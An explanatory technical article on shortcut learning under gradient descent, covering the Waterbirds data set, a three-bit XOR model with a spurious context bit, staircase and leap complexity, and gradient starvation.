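# Shortcut learning by gradient descent: why simple correlations are fitted before complex interactions

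## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model bases its predictions on a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but not in its intended use. The shortcut is often simple, such as the background of a photograph or a single word in a sentence. Most work on the subject concerns neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable values called weights. Gradient descent, the standard method of training them, changes the weights in many small steps that reduce the network's error. Networks trained this way often fit simple correlations before they learn rules that depend on several features together, and they may never learn those rules.

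A much-used example is Waterbirds, a data set that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Only 56 of its 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. The researchers took a network already trained on other photographs and trained it further on this set until it classified every training image correctly. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, with each combination of bird and background weighted by its share of the training set. Its accuracy on the worst combination was 60.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

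The background is the *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the target in the training data but not under the conditions the designer cares about. The bird's appearance is the *core feature*, which determines the target in every setting of interest. Images whose background agrees with the label form the *majority group*, and the rest form the *minority group*. Three species labelled as waterbirds in the data set are really landbirds (*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, 2025), so part of the 40% error rate may come from the labels.

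Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues popularised the term "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), where they argued that many known failures had a common form. One network recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. Another detected pneumonia partly by identifying the hospital that had taken the X-ray, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Older names for related problems include dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. Geirhos and colleagues defined a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues use the word for the feature behind the rule, which is more convenient for studying what a network learns first.

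### Loss, gradient step and feature

In the simplest case a network takes an input x and returns one number, f(x). A positive number stands for the label +1 and a negative number for the label −1. Multiplying f(x) by the true label y gives the *margin*, which is positive when the prediction is correct. A *loss* converts the margin into a penalty. The usual choice for two labels is the logistic loss,

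log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))).

An output of zero costs 0.69. A large positive margin costs almost nothing, and a large negative margin costs roughly its own size.

The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that gives the rate at which the average loss would rise if that weight increased. A *gradient step* moves every weight a short way against its slope:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

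where η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. A step depends only on the slopes at the current weights. At no point does the procedure lay two finished rules side by side and keep the better one, which is why a worse rule can get ahead.

A *feature* is any function that turns the input into a number, such as the brightness of one pixel or the product of two bits. Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, the share of examples on which its sign matches the label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it. They built data with a core feature that was right on 90% of examples and a shortcut that was right less often, then made the shortcut more available by scaling it up. When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core feature and right on 85% of examples,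 the networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear hidden units, which sit between a network's input and output, produced it.

### A three-bit example

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a problem that reduces the matter to three bits, each equal to +1 or −1. The first two, x₁ and x₂, are independent coin flips, and they fix the label by the rule y = −x₁x₂. The label is +1 when the two bits differ and −1 when they match, a rule known as exclusive-or, or XOR. The third bit, x₃, supplies the context, like the background in a photograph. It agrees with y in 90% of cases, whatever the values of x₁ and x₂. (In the full version the input also contains irrelevant random bits, 97 of them in the main simulation.)

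| x₁ | x₂ | y = −x₁x₂ | Share of data with x₃ = y | Share of data with x₃ = −y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 22.5% | 2.5% |

The rule "answer x₃" is right 90% of the time. A rule that uses only x₁ is right at most 50% of the time. When x₁ = +1, for example, y = −x₂, and x₂ is a coin flip. The same limit holds for x₂ alone, but a rule that uses both can be right 100% of the time. Adding just one of them to x₃ gains nothing, because x₁ by itself carries no information about whether x₃ is right, and neither does x₂. Any rule that leaves out x₁ or x₂ is therefore right at most 90% of the time.

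The target y depends on x₁ and x₂ through an *interaction*, meaning that it can be predicted from the two together but not from either one alone. The *order of an interaction* is the number of features that a rule must combine, which is two here. *Parity* extends the same rule to the product of k bits and has order k. The link between x₃ and y has order one. It is also a *context-level correlation* because it relates y to one overall property of the input. Predicting y from x₃ is *marginal prediction*, which uses part of the input and averages over the rest. *Conditional prediction* uses the part that determines y, in this case x₁ and x₂.

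A network that outputs zero everywhere has an average loss of 0.69. With x₃ alone, the best it can do is output about +2.2 or −2.2 (the logarithm of the odds, 9 to 1), which removes a little over half of the loss and leaves 0.33. The remaining loss comes from the minority group, where the network is always wrong, and from the majority group, where it is right but less confident than it would be without those errors. If x₃ became random after training, the shortcut's accuracy would fall to 50%, while the XOR rule's would stay at 100%.

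The example simplifies a bird's appearance to a product of two bits to isolate one difference between the shortcut and the core feature, which is that the core rule needs several features in combination. In real data sets, the shortcut and the core feature also differ in other ways, such as how much of the image each fills.

### Order, persistence and cause

The *order* claim is that networks learn simple features earlier in training than complex ones. People who say this often also mean the *persistence* claim, that simple features still dominate when training ends, or the *cause* claim, that gradient descent is the reason. Any of the three can be true without the others.

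In the three-bit example, the order claim predicts a period of training when the network's output depends on x₃ but not on x₁x₂. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that this happens in a network with one hidden layer. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) describes the general pattern as solutions growing more complex during training. Waterbirds provides rougher evidence. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training after a few passes through the data, accuracy on the worst group of new images was 6.7%, against 60.0% after full training. That fits the order claim, but class imbalance could explain some of the gap. Fewer than a quarter of the training images show waterbirds, so a half-trained network that answers "landbird" in doubtful cases would also fail on waterbirds photographed on land.

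The 60.0% figure is evidence about persistence. It describes a finished network and would be the same whichever feature the network had learned first. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) gives much stronger evidence for persistence, from experiments on data where every feature predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling all the complex features left the networks' score at a perfect 1.00, while scrambling only the simplest one cut it to about 0.5, which is chance. But a network can also learn the core rule after the shortcut. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a larger minority group, the network learned the XOR rule later in training and went on to classify both groups correctly, although it kept x₃ as well.

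There is less agreement on the cause. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language companion to the paper by Geirhos and colleagues, lists four influences on which solutions are easy to learn: architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation. The main alternative to gradient descent as an explanation is the architecture. Perhaps most weight settings that fit the training data compute simple functions, so almost any search would end at one of them. According to *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Valle-Perez and colleagues tested this in 2018. They estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would compute a given function, and found that this was fairly close to the probability of SGD arriving at that function.

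*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) examines the related idea that weight settings which perform well on new data take up more of the space of possible weights than settings which do not. The researchers used small image classifiers whose weights could take only two values, and estimated the test accuracy of a typical random setting that fits all the training images. Gradient training achieved higher test accuracy, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 images to 600. They measured accuracy on ordinary test images, so the result bears on shortcuts only indirectly.

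The version of gradient descent also matters, because an effect attributed to gradient descent may be specific to one learning rate or optimiser. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested whether the bias of a randomly initialised network survives training by varying the size of the initial weights. With plain SGD at a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% to 58.6% depending on that size, even though all the networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training data. With Adam, which adapts the step for each weight, the range was only 4.3 percentage points. A well-tuned SGD recipe removed the difference altogether.

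### What counts as simple

All three claims use the word "simple", but researchers disagree on what it means. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists at least six definitions in use. Four families of measures of simplicity matter most.

- The order of interaction counts the features that a rule must combine. It is one for x₃ and two for −x₁x₂. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) proposes a relative of this measure for trained networks, the effective degree of a polynomial fitted to the network's function.
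- Frequency is how rapidly the output changes as the input varies. For bits, one can count the single-bit flips that reverse the output: one for x₃, two for −x₁x₂. The tendency to fit slowly varying components first is called spectral bias.
- The number of hidden units is the measure that Zhang and colleagues use, with convolutional kernels or attention heads (the corresponding parts of image and language networks) counted in the same way. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's network, whose units output zero for any negative input, two units can reproduce x₃, while the XOR rule needs four.
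- Description length is the number of bits in the shortest program or code that specifies the rule. No procedure can compute it exactly in general, so researchers use stand-ins. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) relies on a measure from file compression, Lempel-Ziv complexity.

When simplicity is measured by description length, the preferred rule depends on the number of training examples, which is not true of the other measures. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression and adds the bits needed to state the rule to the bits needed to correct its predictions on N training examples. In the three-bit example, predicting from x₃ with 90% confidence takes about 0.47 bits per example more than the exact rule. If the XOR rule took 100 bits more to state, it would give the shorter total description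 only beyond about 213 examples. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on modified images of handwritten digits switched features much as this theory predicts. Their prediction is about training set size, whereas the order claim is about time within one training run.

All four measures give the same ranking for x₃ and −x₁x₂, but they can disagree on other functions. For example, the parity of some 50 bits of a 100-bit input takes about 96 bits of information to specify which 50, and the instruction "multiply them" adds little. A weighted sum of all 100 bits, with an arbitrary eight-bit weight on each, takes 800 bits to state. The parity is therefore far simpler by description length, but it is far more complex by frequency and by order of interaction, which is 50 for the parity and one for the sum. Gradient descent fits weighted sums easily, whereas Paren notes that parities of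 this kind are provably hard to learn. Paren adds that the various measures probably agree closely outside such carefully constructed cases.

Even a single measure can give two results, depending on what counts as a feature. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned location rather than shape, and its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer matched the label. This shortcut is an XOR rule of order two if the features are "left or right" and "top or bottom". It has order one if the features are pixels, which is what the network received, because subtracting the total brightness in two of the corners from the total in the other two separates the classes.

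## Why the first gradients carry single-feature correlations and not interactions

What a network learns first depends on the gradient of the loss at its initial weights. A short calculation gives this gradient for a network with one hidden layer.

### The update to one hidden unit

Each hidden unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU) with an incoming weight wᵢ for each of the d inputs and one outgoing weight a. It computes the sum w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d, replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, and adds a times the result to the network's output. A unit is *active* on x if w·x is positive.

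The slope of the loss with respect to wᵢ is the product of two simpler slopes. The logistic loss changes with the output f(x) at the rate −y/(1 + e^(y·f(x))). The output changes with wᵢ at the rate a·xᵢ if the unit is active, and not at all otherwise. Initial weights are usually small, so f(x) is close to zero on every input and the first slope is close to −y/2. One gradient step then gives

change in wᵢ ≈ (η·a/2) × average of [y·xᵢ where the unit is active, 0 elsewhere].

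We can call the average in this formula the *pull* towards xᵢ. It depends only on the data and the unit's own incoming weights, not on other units. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) uses this fact to follow each unit separately while the network's outputs stay near zero. Once the outputs grow, the factor 1/(1 + e^(y·f(x))) moves away from ½ by an amount that depends on the whole network, so the units start to influence one another.

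### Both pulls in the three-bit example

The full version of the three-bit example has 100 input bits, with y = −x₁x₂ and x₃ = y in 90% of cases.

The product y·x₃ is +1 in 90% of cases and −1 in 10%, so it averages 0.8. A unit with random weights is active on about half of the inputs in both the majority and the minority group, so the pull towards x₃ is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the same value as ½ − λ, where λ is the minority group's share of the data, here 0.1.

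For x₁, the product is y·x₁ = −x₁x₂x₁ = −x₂, because x₁² = 1, and −x₂ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If the unit were active equally often for both values of x₂, the pull would be exactly zero. It is nonzero only because the unit's weight on x₂ makes it active slightly more often for one value than for the other.

To estimate how much more often the unit is active when x₂ = +1, suppose that all 100 weights have the same size c, with random signs, and that w₂ = +c. The other 99 terms add up to a random number with a standard deviation of about 10c. Its distribution is close to a bell curve with a height at the centre of 0.4/(10c) = 0.04/c. The value of x₂ affects whether the unit is active only when this sum is between −c and +c, which has a probability of about 2c × 0.04/c = 0.08. Within this range, the unit is active when x₂ = +1, which is half of the time. Outside it, the two values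 of x₂ cancel in the average. With inactive inputs counted as zero, the average of x₂ is therefore 0.08 × ½ = 0.04, and the pull towards x₁ is −0.04.

With unequal weights, the pull towards x₁ is about −0.4 × w₂/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. (This 0.4 is the height of the bell curve and is unrelated to the 0.4 for x₃.) When d = 100, a typical weight is a tenth of ‖w‖, so the typical size of the pull is again about 0.04. In general, this size falls as 1/√d, whereas the pull towards x₃ does not depend on d.

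The pull towards x₃ also makes every unit push the output towards the rule "answer x₃". A unit with a positive outgoing weight gains positive weight on x₃ and raises the output when x₃ = +1, while a unit with a negative outgoing weight gains negative weight on x₃ and lowers the output when x₃ = −1. The pull towards x₁, by contrast, has a random sign that depends on w₂, and averages to zero across units.

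The XOR rule is still present in the first gradient, as a small feedback loop. The pull towards x₁ is proportional to −w₂ and the pull towards x₂ to −w₁, so the difference w₁ − w₂ grows at a rate proportional to its own size in a unit with positive a, as does the sum w₁ + w₂ in a unit with negative a. Computing XOR requires these combinations, but they have to grow from small random starting values, while the weight on x₃ receives a steady push from the start. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulation, the learning rate was 0.05 and a started at the same size as ‖w‖. At the initial rates, the weight on x₃ would change by the size of a typical starting weight in about five steps, and the weight on x₁ in about fifty.

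XOR is not a hard problem on its own. Glasgow proves that ordinary SGD learns it from a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors, and that the useful combination of weights grows exponentially in the first phase, which lasts about log(d)/η steps. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that with a strong shortcut in the data, the weights on x₃ grow so quickly that the approximation that outputs are near zero holds for only about log(log d)/η steps. The XOR combination of weights has hardly changed by the time this approximation fails.

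### Parities of higher order

The same calculation works for a parity of any order. If y is the product of k bits, then y·x₁ is the product of the other k − 1, and the pull towards x₁ is the average of that product over active inputs. For an irrelevant bit, the product has k + 1 factors. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, calculate these averages for a unit whose weights all have the same size. For 101 bits, their formula gives the following absolute values. The last column is the number of examples needed for the pull to be as large as the random error in estimating it.

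| Order of the parity | Pull towards each relevant bit | Examples needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | a few |
| 2 | 0.04 | about 300 |
| 3 | exactly 0 | – |
| 4 | 0.0004 | about 3 million |
| 5 | exactly 0 | – |
| 6 | 0.00001 | about 3 billion |

For products of an even number of bits, k, the pull shrinks roughly as d^(−(k−1)/2), so adding two bits makes it about d times smaller. LaBonte and Muthukumar used batches of 5,000 examples, for which the random error is about 0.01. That is small enough to detect the pull of an XOR but not that of a four-bit parity.

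The zeros come from a symmetry. For any input x, a unit that compares its sum with zero is active on either x or its opposite −x, but not both. Reversing every bit leaves a product of two or four bits unchanged, so such a product averages to zero over the active inputs, just as it does over all inputs. When k is odd, the relevant product has an even number of factors, so the pull is zero. A one-hidden-layer ReLU network of this kind cannot compute a three-bit parity. Practical networks avoid the problem by adding a constant, called a bias, to each unit's sum. If the bias is large enough to change which inputs activate the unit, the symmetry breaks and the pull is small rather than zero.

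Learning is possible because the pull towards relevant bits differs from the pull towards irrelevant ones. For XOR, the pull towards an irrelevant bit is about 0.0004, a hundredth of the pull towards x₁ or x₂. Barak and colleagues prove that, for even k and a suitable starting point, a single gradient step on a batch of roughly d^k examples can pick out the relevant bits. They also trained networks of many designs with ordinary small batches, on parities of two to four bits among 10, 20 or 30. For some learning rate, every design reached 100% accuracy in at least a fifth of the runs, and the number of steps needed grew roughly as d raised to a power proportional to k.

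In these experiments, the error barely moved for most of the training time and then fell quickly. During the flat period, SGD seems to have been following a small but consistent pull rather than searching at random for the right bits. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million repeated runs did. The weights also moved steadily away from their starting values while the error was flat, as they would under such a pull.

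### The staircase property

A high-order interaction becomes much easier to learn if the target also contains the right lower-order terms. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared two targets on random 30-bit inputs. One was the product of ten bits, x₁x₂⋯x₁₀. The other was a sum of ten products, each with one more factor than the last:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀.

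The same five-layer network, with the same training settings, learned the sum almost perfectly but made no progress on the single product alone. That product is the last term of the sum, and the network did learn it when trained on the sum. Measurements during training showed that the network learned the products in order of length.

This follows from the pull formula, with y replaced by the target minus the current output, because these targets are numbers rather than labels and training uses the squared error. In the short staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the first term gives every unit a strong pull towards x₁. Once the network has fitted that term, x₁x₂ is the simplest part of what remains. Its pull towards x₂ is the average of x₁ over active inputs, which is 0.04 for a random unit when d = 100. But the units now have large weights on x₁, and the average rises to 0.34 if a unit's weight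 on x₁ is as large as the length of the vector of its other weights. Similarly, the third term gives a pull of 0.25 towards x₃ in a unit whose bias makes it active only when x₁ and x₂ are both +1.

When the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, there is no single-bit term to learn first. The gradient on a unit's weight for each bit depends on the product of the unit's weights for the other two bits, which are both still small and random.

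Abbe and colleagues' original definition required every product of two or more bits to contain another product from the target with exactly one fewer factor. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) relaxed this requirement. A target has the merged-staircase property if its products can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new bit. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ qualifies because the single-bit terms already introduce all four bits in the long product. The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ does not, because its second term introduces two new bits.

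For a one-hidden-layer network that uses each example once, they proved that this property is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to d. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, which lacks this property, the weight on x₂ can grow only if the weight on x₃ already has, and vice versa, so neither grows with that many examples. The property is also nearly sufficient, except for targets with special symmetries, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. Swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves this target unchanged, and training never distinguishes x₁ from x₂ or x₃ from x₄. Almost any change to the coefficients removes the difficulty. In a simulation with 100 input bits and a four-term staircase, the network again learned the terms in order of degree.

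Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, tested staircase targets on inputs that follow bell curves of different widths. For targets of one, two and three terms, the loss fell in one, two and three steps, at roughly the times that a small set of equations predicted. In these equations, how fast the network learns a term depends on both the term's order and the spread of its inputs. A network can therefore learn a product of two widely varying inputs before it learns a single input that varies very little. Order alone determines the learning sequence only when the inputs have similar scales, as bits do. The equations treat all hidden units as interchangeable, and they predict the loss less well for targets on which units specialise strongly.

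### Leap complexity

Many targets are neither full staircases nor single products. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) grade them by their *leap*, the smallest number L such that the target's products can be ordered so that each introduces at most L new bits. A merged staircase has leap 1, and a single product of k bits has leap k. The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has leap 4 because its last product introduces four new bits, x₄ to x₇.

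They conjecture that SGD needs about

d^max(L−1, 1) steps

to learn a target of leap L, up to logarithmic factors. Each step costs about d operations per unit, so total computing time grows as d^max(L, 2). For d = 100, leaving out constants and logarithms, a leap of 3 means 10,000 steps and a leap of 4 means a million.

The formula gives the same power of d for leaps of 1 and 2. A single-bit rule has leap 1 and XOR has leap 2, so leap complexity does not distinguish the shortcut in the three-bit example from the core rule. The shortcut's advantage there comes from the tenfold difference in initial pull, which affects constants and logarithmic factors. Shortcuts have a much larger advantage over interactions of order three or more.

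The conjecture covers fully connected networks with random starting weights and a target that depends on a small, fixed number of inputs. What Abbe and colleagues proved is narrower. Their proof applies to bell-curve inputs and certain families of products, and to a modified procedure that trains one layer at a time and limits the size of the weights. They supported the wider claim with experiments on ordinary training. In one, a network with 300 hidden units and 100 input bits learned

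x₁ + x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₉ + x₁⋯x₁₄,

where each dotted product includes all the bits in between. The terms introduce 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits. The error came down in separate drops, after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, as the formula predicts. The long flat stretches in between are times when the weights sit near a saddle point, a place where the gradient is almost zero.

Deeper networks may be able to learn other kinds of staircase functions. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) defines "hierarchical staircase functions", a wider class that includes merged staircases on a fixed number of bits as its depth-two case.

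### Using each example more than once

The results on merged staircases and leaps assume that training never uses the same example twice, but in practice networks often pass over their training data many times. In *Repetita Iuvant*, Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) studied the smallest departure from this assumption, in which each gradient step uses its example twice in a row. For Gaussian inputs, they measured how long the hidden weights take to line up with the relevant inputs to a fixed degree.

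With this small change, about d·(log d)² examples were enough for every polynomial target that depends on a few inputs. This includes the product x₁x₂x₃, which needs about d² examples when SGD sees each one once. Abbe and colleagues had conjectured in 2023 that reuse would bring a smaller saving, reducing the requirement to d^max(L/2, 1), which is d^1.5 for this product. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) reports that full-batch gradient descent needs fewer examples than one-pass SGD for targets that depend on a single combination of the inputs.

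Reusing an example helps because its first use shifts the unit's weights along x by an amount proportional to y. When the example returns, the unit's sum and slope have both changed by amounts that depend on y, so the second update contains powers of y such as y². When the inputs follow bell curves, y² = x₁²x₂²x₃² tends to be large where x₁² is large, and the same holds for x₂² and x₃². Individual inputs can therefore help predict y² even when none of them helps predict y, which lets the second update detect the interaction.

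This mechanism does not make a parity easier to learn, because a parity is always +1 or −1, so y² is always 1 and every higher power equals either 1 or y. Arnaboldi and colleagues confirmed that the sign of x₁x₂x₃, a three-way parity of the inputs' signs, stays hard to learn when each example is used twice. The XOR rule in the three-bit example also has labels of ±1, so this mechanism would not speed it up either. Reusing examples can still reduce the number of distinct examples needed to learn a parity. When Barak and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on small samples, with a penalty on large weights, the networks first memorised the sample and only much later classified new inputs correctly.

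Staircase structure still matters when training reuses data. When Arnaboldi and colleagues added the term x₁² − 1 to the sign of x₁x₂x₃, the network learned x₁ first and then x₂ and x₃, all within about d·log d steps.

### Which simple terms help

Learning the simple parts of a target first can therefore help a network learn the harder parts, a process Abbe and colleagues describe as an adaptive curriculum. By their formula, a product of six bits on its own takes about d⁵ steps to learn. Adding the product of the first three bits to the target reduces this to about d², and adding enough terms to form a complete staircase reduces it to about d. Methods that only reweight a fixed set of features cannot use the easier terms in this way, and need about d⁶ examples in all three cases.

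A simple term helps a network learn an interaction only if the two share features. In x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, fitting the first two terms does not help with the last, so the target has leap 2. The shortcut in the three-bit example is unhelpful for the same reason. (Leap complexity does not formally apply there, because it assumes independent inputs and x₃ is correlated with x₁x₂.) The pull towards x₁ is minus the average of x₂ over active inputs. When a unit's weight on x₃ becomes large, x₃ largely determines whether the unit is active. Since x₃ alone carries no information about x₂, the average moves closer to zero, and the pull towards the interaction weakens as the shortcut is fitted.

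## What happens when a shortcut competes with an interaction

The first gradients favour x₃ over the XOR rule, but this alone does not rule out the network learning XOR soon afterwards. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, if the shortcut is strong enough, the network does not learn XOR within the time it would need without the shortcut.

### The theorem and the phases of training

Their data are the full version of the three-bit example, with d bits and a minority group that makes up a share m of the data. Each unit of the one-hidden-layer network starts with an incoming weight vector of small length θ in a random direction and an outgoing weight of +θ or −θ. SGD trains both layers together on the logistic loss, using a fresh batch at every step. The proof requires batches larger than d by a factor of some power of log d, which keeps each batch's gradient close to the average over all possible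 data.

The theorem assumes that m shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows. Training then reaches a point where, with high probability, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group, for a constant C. As d grows, these accuracies tend to 1 and 0, so the network's predicted label equals x₃ on almost every input. The theorem covers a training period of about log(d)/η steps. Glasgow showed that this is enough to learn XOR when the data contain no shortcut. Because the minority group shrinks, average accuracy also tends to 1, so an ordinary test set would not reveal the failure on the minority group.

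A unit helps to predict x₃ only if its weight on x₃ has the same sign as its outgoing weight. At the start of training, these signs differ in about half of the units. The gradient corrects them in about √(log d / d)/η steps, or four or five steps for 100 bits and a learning rate of 0.05.

The weights on x₃ then grow exponentially, because each unit's incoming weight grows in proportion to its outgoing weight and vice versa. With a 10% minority and the same learning rate, both weights multiply by about 2.7 every 50 steps. The XOR combination of weights lags only because its initial gradient is weaker; the shortcut does not yet slow its growth. By the end of the phase, the network's answer matches x₃ on nearly all inputs.

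Suppression begins in the last phase, which takes up most of the training period. The network's output is now close to +g when x₃ = +1 and −g when x₃ = −1, where g increases with the square of the weights on x₃. The margin is therefore about +g throughout the majority group and −g throughout the minority group. A unit's weight on x₃, w₃, follows the rule

change in w₃ ≈ η·w₃·(1 − m − 1/(1 + e^(−g))).

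The bracket equals ½ − m when g is zero and shrinks as g grows. It reaches zero at g = log((1 − m)/m), the best output possible using x₃ alone. For a 10% minority, this value is about 2.2.

The assumption about m comes from this rule. The proof requires the weights on x₃ to keep growing until the end of the phase, when g is about log(log d). The bracket is then roughly 1/log d − m, which is positive only if m is smaller than 1/log d. LaBonte and Muthukumar use the assumption nowhere else. The threshold falls slowly, from 0.22 for 100 bits to 0.07 for a million, but the theorem describes a limit and does not establish whether a 10% minority counts as small for any particular d.

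The proof also covers only one hidden layer and binary inputs. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) extends the analysis of XOR to normally distributed inputs, where many examples lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the classes, but its data contain no shortcut. The theorem's large batches may matter more in practice. According to *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, small batches and high learning rates make networks rely less on shortcuts, while gradient descent on the whole data set does not. The theorem's nearly noise-free gradients may therefore make networks especially likely to rely on shortcuts.

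### Gradient starvation

The suppression occurs because the logistic loss weights each example's contribution to the gradient by 1/(1 + e^margin), the factor that was close to ½ in the first steps. An example with a large positive margin therefore contributes almost nothing.

Suppose that the network has fitted x₃ as well as possible and has learned nothing about XOR. The margin in the majority group is log((1 − m)/m), which gives each example a weight of m. In the minority group the margin has the opposite sign and the weight is 1 − m. Averaged over the data, the weight is

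(1 − m)·m + m·(1 − m) = 2m(1 − m).

The XOR rule is right on every example, so the two groups' gradient contributions towards it add up. The gradient towards the interaction, measured by this average weight, has fallen from 0.5 to 2m(1 − m), which is 0.18 for a 10% minority and 0.02 for a 1% minority. The weights on x₃ have stopped growing because the two groups' contributions to their gradient are equal and opposite.

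With a 10% minority, a tenth of the examples supply half of the remaining gradient. In effect, the network trains on balanced groups, but with smaller steps. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) derive the same result as a ratio in *Complexity Matters*. If m is the minority's share of the examples, the gradient towards the core rule is 4m(1 − m) times what it would be if the shortcut were uncorrelated with the label. The gradient is therefore 36% as large with a 10% minority and 4% as large with a 1% minority.

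Researchers call this effect *gradient starvation*, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrated it with two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and the Adam optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

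A penalty on large outputs did bring it back. This supports the explanation, because the penalty stops the network from becoming so confident in one feature that the examples no longer contribute to the gradient. Pezeshki and colleagues also proved that strengthening the stronger of two coupled features reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. Their proof treats the network as a linear function of its weights, so its features stay fixed during training. The XOR theorem does not need this simplification, and it describes how hidden units acquire features.

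Squared error slows the core rule just as much in the three-bit example, although Pezeshki and colleagues tie starvation to the logistic loss. With a 10% minority, the best prediction from x₃ under squared error is 0.8·x₃, which leaves an error of 0.2 on majority examples and 1.8 on minority examples. The average error again falls to 36% of its value before training, from 1 to 0.36.

Besides causing starvation, the shortcut suppresses the interaction because x₃ increasingly determines when individual units are active. Once a unit's weight on x₃ is larger than the combined sizes of its other weights, no change to x₁ or x₂ can switch the unit on or off, and its pull towards each of them is exactly zero. Qiu and colleagues prove a similar result for parities of other orders. A network that has learned the shortcut can therefore learn XOR only in units whose activity is not determined by x₃ alone.

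### When the minority share stays fixed

If m does not shrink with d, the weights on x₃ stop growing at a finite size and the pull towards XOR never falls below a fixed level. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse this case with a simplified model of a single unit. Once the shortcut has reached its best fit, the unit's XOR weights grow exponentially at a rate of

2m(1 − m) × log((1 − m)/m)

per unit of training time, where one step counts as η units. The logarithm appears because a stronger shortcut gives the unit a larger outgoing weight, which speeds up whatever else the unit learns.

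The table applies their formula to a learning rate of 0.05 and XOR weights that start at 0.001, a typical value in their simulations with 100 bits. The last column shows the number of steps from when the shortcut is fully fitted.

| Minority share | Pull towards the interaction | Relative to data with no shortcut | Steps until XOR overtakes x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.375 | 75% | 340 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 36% | 370 |
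| 1% | 0.02 | 4% | 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.4% | 11,400 |

The model leaves out constant factors, so the ratios between rows are more informative than the step counts. Reducing the minority share from 10% to 1% makes the pull nine times smaller but the wait less than five times longer.

If m is about 1/log d, the formula gives a time proportional to (log d)²/log(log d) for XOR to overtake the shortcut. That is longer than the training period in the theorem, which is proportional to log d. The theorem therefore establishes a long delay but leaves open whether a network trained for longer would learn the XOR rule.

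In simulations with 100 bits and ten hidden units, several units began to learn XOR around step 500 when the minority group was large enough. These units had small weights on x₃, while the units with large weights on x₃ did not learn XOR. The network had split into two subnetworks, and the XOR subnetwork was bigger when the minority group was bigger. The simplified model instead puts both features in one unit. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no proof for the whole network in this case.

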